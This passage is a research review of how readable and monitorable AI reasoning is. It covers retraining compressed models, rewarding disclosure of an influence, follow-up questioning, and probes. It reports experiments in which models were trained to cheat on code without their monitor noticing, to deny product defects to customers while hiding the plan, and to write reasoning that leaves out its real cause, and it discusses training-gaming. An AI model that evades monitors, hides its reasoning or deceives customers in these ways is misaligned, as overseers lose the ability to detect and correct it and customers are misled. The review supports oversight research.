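But the developer could have compressed the model less instead of retraining it. After 100 steps of compression, the model wrote about as much as the retrained one, and it scored slightly lower on GPQA-Diamond, almost the same on MMLU-Pro and higher on AIME. Stopping the length penalty earlier would therefore have achieved most of the average improvement. Retraining did more for the worst reasoning on GPQA-Diamond, where the lowest-scoring of four attempts at each question averaged 3.444 for the retrained model and 3.335 for the model compressed for 100 steps.

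Retraining didn't undo all the effects of compression. Accuracy on AIME fell from 77.9% to 58.8% under the length penalty and recovered only to 64.2%. Compression had also given the model more control over its reasoning. After an adjustment for length, the original model followed instructions about the form of its reasoning 3.2% of the time, the compressed model 6.1%, and the retrained model 7.0%.

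### Models that had learned to hide

Anwar and colleagues also retrained the small programming model that had learned to cheat without its monitor noticing. The table shows the results in percent, with and without the limit on what a piece of reasoning can lead to.

| Model | Solutions that cheat | Correct solutions | Cheating caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against the monitor | 86.3 | 11.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
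| Retrained with the limit | 26.6 | 48.6 | 37.4 | 3.9 |
| Retrained without the limit | 10.7 | 20.7 | 54.5 | 20.1 |

With the limit, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of solutions to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less. If it had cheated as often as before and the monitor had caught 37.4% of cases, 54% of solutions would still have contained undetected cheating. Without the limit, the model cheated even less, but many of its solutions were wrong. That version would still score better on g-mean² (0.44 against 0.36) because the metric doesn't measure how useful the model is.

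Rewarding a model for informative text makes it more honest. Anwar and colleagues distinguish two ways for the text to become more informative. In revelation, the model keeps cheating but writes that it is doing so. In replacement, it switches to different reasoning that leads to a different result. Because the earlier training had penalised open talk of cheating, it was probably easier for the model to switch to honest reasoning and correct code than to admit to cheating.

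One experiment swapped reasoning between a cheating model and a retrained version of it. The cheating model solved 12.0% of tasks after its own reasoning, but 47.6% when it continued from the retrained model's reasoning. The retrained model solved 48.2% from the same starting points. The cheating model could therefore already have solved far more tasks, and retraining mainly changed its reasoning. A model that had no honest way of doing a task would not improve like this.

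In another experiment, researchers used synthetic documents to teach GPT-OSS-120B to deny product defects to customers, and then to tell it that a monitor was looking for such plans. In its reasoning, the model might mention an internal report of a privacy leak, then argue that the answer had to be no because the company had published no notice. It denied 55.6% of the defects, and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. After retraining, it denied 24.5% of the defects, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the denials, though the denial rate varied widely between runs. The researchers had caused all of these problems deliberately, and nobody has yet shown that the method repairs problems that arise on their own in stronger models.

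### Is fuller text truer text?

High scores for legibility and coverage don't show that the written steps are the model's real reasons, as GPT-5.2's answers to the vehicle dilemma illustrated.

The reward has the same weakness. Suppose a model recommends whatever treatment a colleague favours and writes a clinical argument for it each time. Each argument predicts its recommendation perfectly, so the model earns a high reward for text that leaves out the real reason. If the model defers so reliably that its output never varies, the reward is zero whatever it writes and gives no signal for changing the text. This method is therefore especially unlikely to reveal a consistent bias.

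A model can also make its reasoning informative just by stating the answer. In the customer-service examples that Anwar and colleagues publish, the retrained model's reasoning typically ends with a line such as "Final answer: yes". A reader can predict a one-word output from that line alone, though the reasoning in these examples also cites the internal evidence for the answer.

Anwar and colleagues checked whether the reasoning affected the answer by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and looking for passages that changed the probability of its final answer by more than ten percentage points. On GPQA-Diamond, 37.4% of the compressed model's reasoning texts contained such a passage. The share rose to 41.9% after retraining, the same as for the original model, but the margins of error overlap heavily. Even a clear rise would show only that the text influenced the answer,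 and something the model never mentioned could still have influenced it too.

Retraining to recover legibility can also undo the restriction. On Scruples, where OpenAI had found very low monitorability, retraining nearly doubled the average length of GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, from 33 sentences to 61, but the share of texts with an influential passage rose only from 15% to 18%.

### Asking afterwards

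OpenAI's method of asking follow-up questions requires no training. Someone asks the model a question such as "Did you do something sketchy?" with its original prompt, reasoning and answer still in its context. A transformer can use its stored calculations for earlier text as well as the text itself, so its reasoning about the question may reveal something it didn't write down before. On average across four of OpenAI's reasoning models, asking the question several times and showing the monitor all the resulting reasoning worked better than asking once. OpenAI calls these results preliminary because it tried only a few kinds of question.

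Asking a model follow-up questions uses extra tokens only when someone asks them. Suppose a response at low effort takes 1,000 tokens and a follow-up takes 2,000. Questioning the model about 5% of its responses raises the average to 1,100 tokens. But the deployer has to select that 5%, and the original reasoning may give no reason for suspicion. The deployer could choose responses at random or use a monitor that reads the model's actions. Questions also come too late to prevent harm unless the software holds back the action until the model has replied.

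AISI found that every model it tested for cheating attempted it, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked. They often had not mentioned the cheating in their reasoning, which is when an overseer would most need a truthful answer.

### Rewarding a model for admitting an influence

A developer who knows which influences to look for can reward disclosure directly. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, built pairs of prompts that differ only in an added influence, such as a suggested answer, extra evidence, or pressure to deceive or to underperform. During reinforcement learning, one call to a grading model checks whether the answer follows the influence, without seeing the reasoning. A separate call checks whether the reasoning openly gives the influence as a reason and commits to the corresponding answer, without seeing the answer itself. The reward is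 as follows:

| | Reasoning admits the influence | Reasoning doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the influence | +4 | −2 |
| Answer doesn't follow it | −2 | 0 |

They also tried two kinds of distillation from a copy of the model that had instructions to explain the role of the influence.

To judge the results, Fu and colleagues improved on the lenient scoring of planted cues. In the earlier example, the cue caused at least two thirds of the cued answers, and the monitor flagged half of all cued answers. The adjusted detection rate of 75% is the best case, in which the monitor flagged only answers that the cue had caused. If it flagged all the others first, it caught just 25% of the answers that the cue caused:

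lowest possible rate = (0.50 + 0.667 − 1) / 0.667 = 0.25

Fu and colleagues tested three models with three training methods and three monitors. The best-case score rose in all 27 combinations, and the worst-case score rose in 26. Mistral Small improved most. After reinforcement learning, with GPT-OSS-120B as the monitor, its best-case score rose from 0.46 to 0.76 and its worst-case score rose from 0.37 to 0.62. Qwen3.5-9B never gained more than about 0.06.

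One test question asks for the main selling point of a VPN app that secretly collects its users' data, and adds that the product manager's promotion depends on downloads. Qwen3.5-9B chose privacy both before and after training, so its answer remained just as deceptive, but its reasoning changed. Before training, it wrote that it had to refuse to deceive people, and then chose privacy anyway. After training, it wrote that it was choosing privacy because of the pressure for downloads. Two monitors flagged the reasoning in none of four attempts before training and in all four afterward, and a third went from one flag to four.

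The reward could encourage the model to give in to pressure, because giving in openly earns 4 while ignoring the pressure earns nothing. A developer would have to check that training hadn't made the model easier to pressure. The method also depends on influences that someone can add to a prompt, which excludes goals the model acquired in training. Fu and colleagues did not test models that were trying to avoid detection, and they say that better scores don't establish greater faithfulness.

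### Choosing what the model practises on

Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks often makes a model easier to monitor at first, without any special reward, but how much depends on the tasks. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026), Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 on maths, code, science, and instructions with constraints that a program can check. In the first 300 steps, the monitorability score, g-mean², rose by up to 0.17 with instruction-following tasks but only 0.06 with science. After that, gains were small, and with maths the score fell slightly.

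Adding instruction-following tasks to the training mixture raised Qwen3-4B's peak score from 0.542 to 0.633, and the smaller model's from 0.420 to 0.500. Training on these tasks in a final stage instead worked at least as well, with peaks of 0.639 and 0.566, although those models trained for 1,200 steps in total rather than 800. A developer could add this stage to a finished model, but should also measure controllability, since practice at following instructions might also help a model shape its reasoning on request.

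A tighter limit on response length did not lower scores in these experiments. When Xiong and colleagues raised the maximum response length during maths training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the smaller model's average score fell from 0.36 to 0.29. This fits the earlier finding that hard budgets damage reasoning less than stated targets do. Problem difficulty mattered more, with a score of 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on difficult ones.

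Xiong and colleagues warn of a "false sense of monitorability". In the models with the best monitorability scores, the answer tended to draw more on the prompt and less on the reasoning, judging by the network's attention weights. Because the tests plant their cues in the prompt, a model could score well by relying on it, even if the reasoning had little to do with the answer. To check this, they changed the conclusion of a draft and looked at whether the answer changed too. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the smaller model.

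### Reading the network when the text fails

If a model's written reasoning is missing or misleading, a developer can read the model's internal state with a probe, which is a simple classifier. Ri and colleagues used one to predict refusals from the first token of a model's reasoning.

Anwar and colleagues compared how well a probe and two monitors that read text could predict, from part of a model's reasoning, whether the model would go on to respond safely. On harmful requests from the HarmBench set, the probe had a balanced accuracy of 71.4%, and the monitors had 60.5% and 63.8%. After the model was retrained, these figures rose to 80.2%, 70.2% and 74.6%. Better text therefore brought the monitors roughly to the probe's earlier accuracy.

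Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found a smaller advantage on seven difficult tasks that involved reading a model's reasoning, where probes and other simple classifiers did slightly better on average than language models acting as monitors. One of the better methods only weighed how often words appeared, so part of the advantage came from learning from examples rather than from looking inside the network.

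A probe learns from labelled examples, so it finds only the kinds of behaviour that someone thought to label. It gives a score with no explanation, which would help an investigator much less than a written plan. Further training can also change how the network represents a concept, so an old probe may stop working. A customer who sees only a closed model's output can't use a probe.

### Will the training carry over?

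*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 AISI report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, addresses the larger problem of what could replace readable reasoning. It examines behaviour, chains of thought, internal activations, memory and honesty training as sources of evidence about a model, and concludes that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless developers act. According to a summary by its lead author Jordan Taylor, developers have begun to use simple probes in some products, but more advanced ways of reading a network's internal state are not mature enough for broad safety-critical use.

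AISI reports that many of the experts interviewed thought training models to support oversight could become central to oversight as models need to write down less of their reasoning. But they disagreed about whether such training would carry over to real use. One reason for doubt is training-gaming, in which a model behaves as its trainers want during training so that it can behave differently later. Such a model would write candid reasoning only where developers check for it.

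Taylor's summary also recommends keeping the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training, so that they remain an independent check. Retraining a model's reasoning to be more informative conflicts with that advice. Anwar and colleagues can reply that their reward doesn't include a monitor's verdict, so the model has nothing specific to evade. But the reward still puts direct pressure on the reasoning text, so after training a developer can't be sure whether the reasoning looks open because the model is open or because training rewarded that appearance. Probes could provide a separate check if the developer kept them out of training.

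Researchers could test whether the gains last by retraining a model, continuing with ordinary reinforcement learning, and then rewarding it for hiding a kind of misbehaviour that was absent from the retraining. If monitors not used in the training still caught the misbehaviour, that would be much stronger evidence that the gains carry over. Anwar and colleagues say they have yet to test whether the gains survive later training or pressure to evade monitors.
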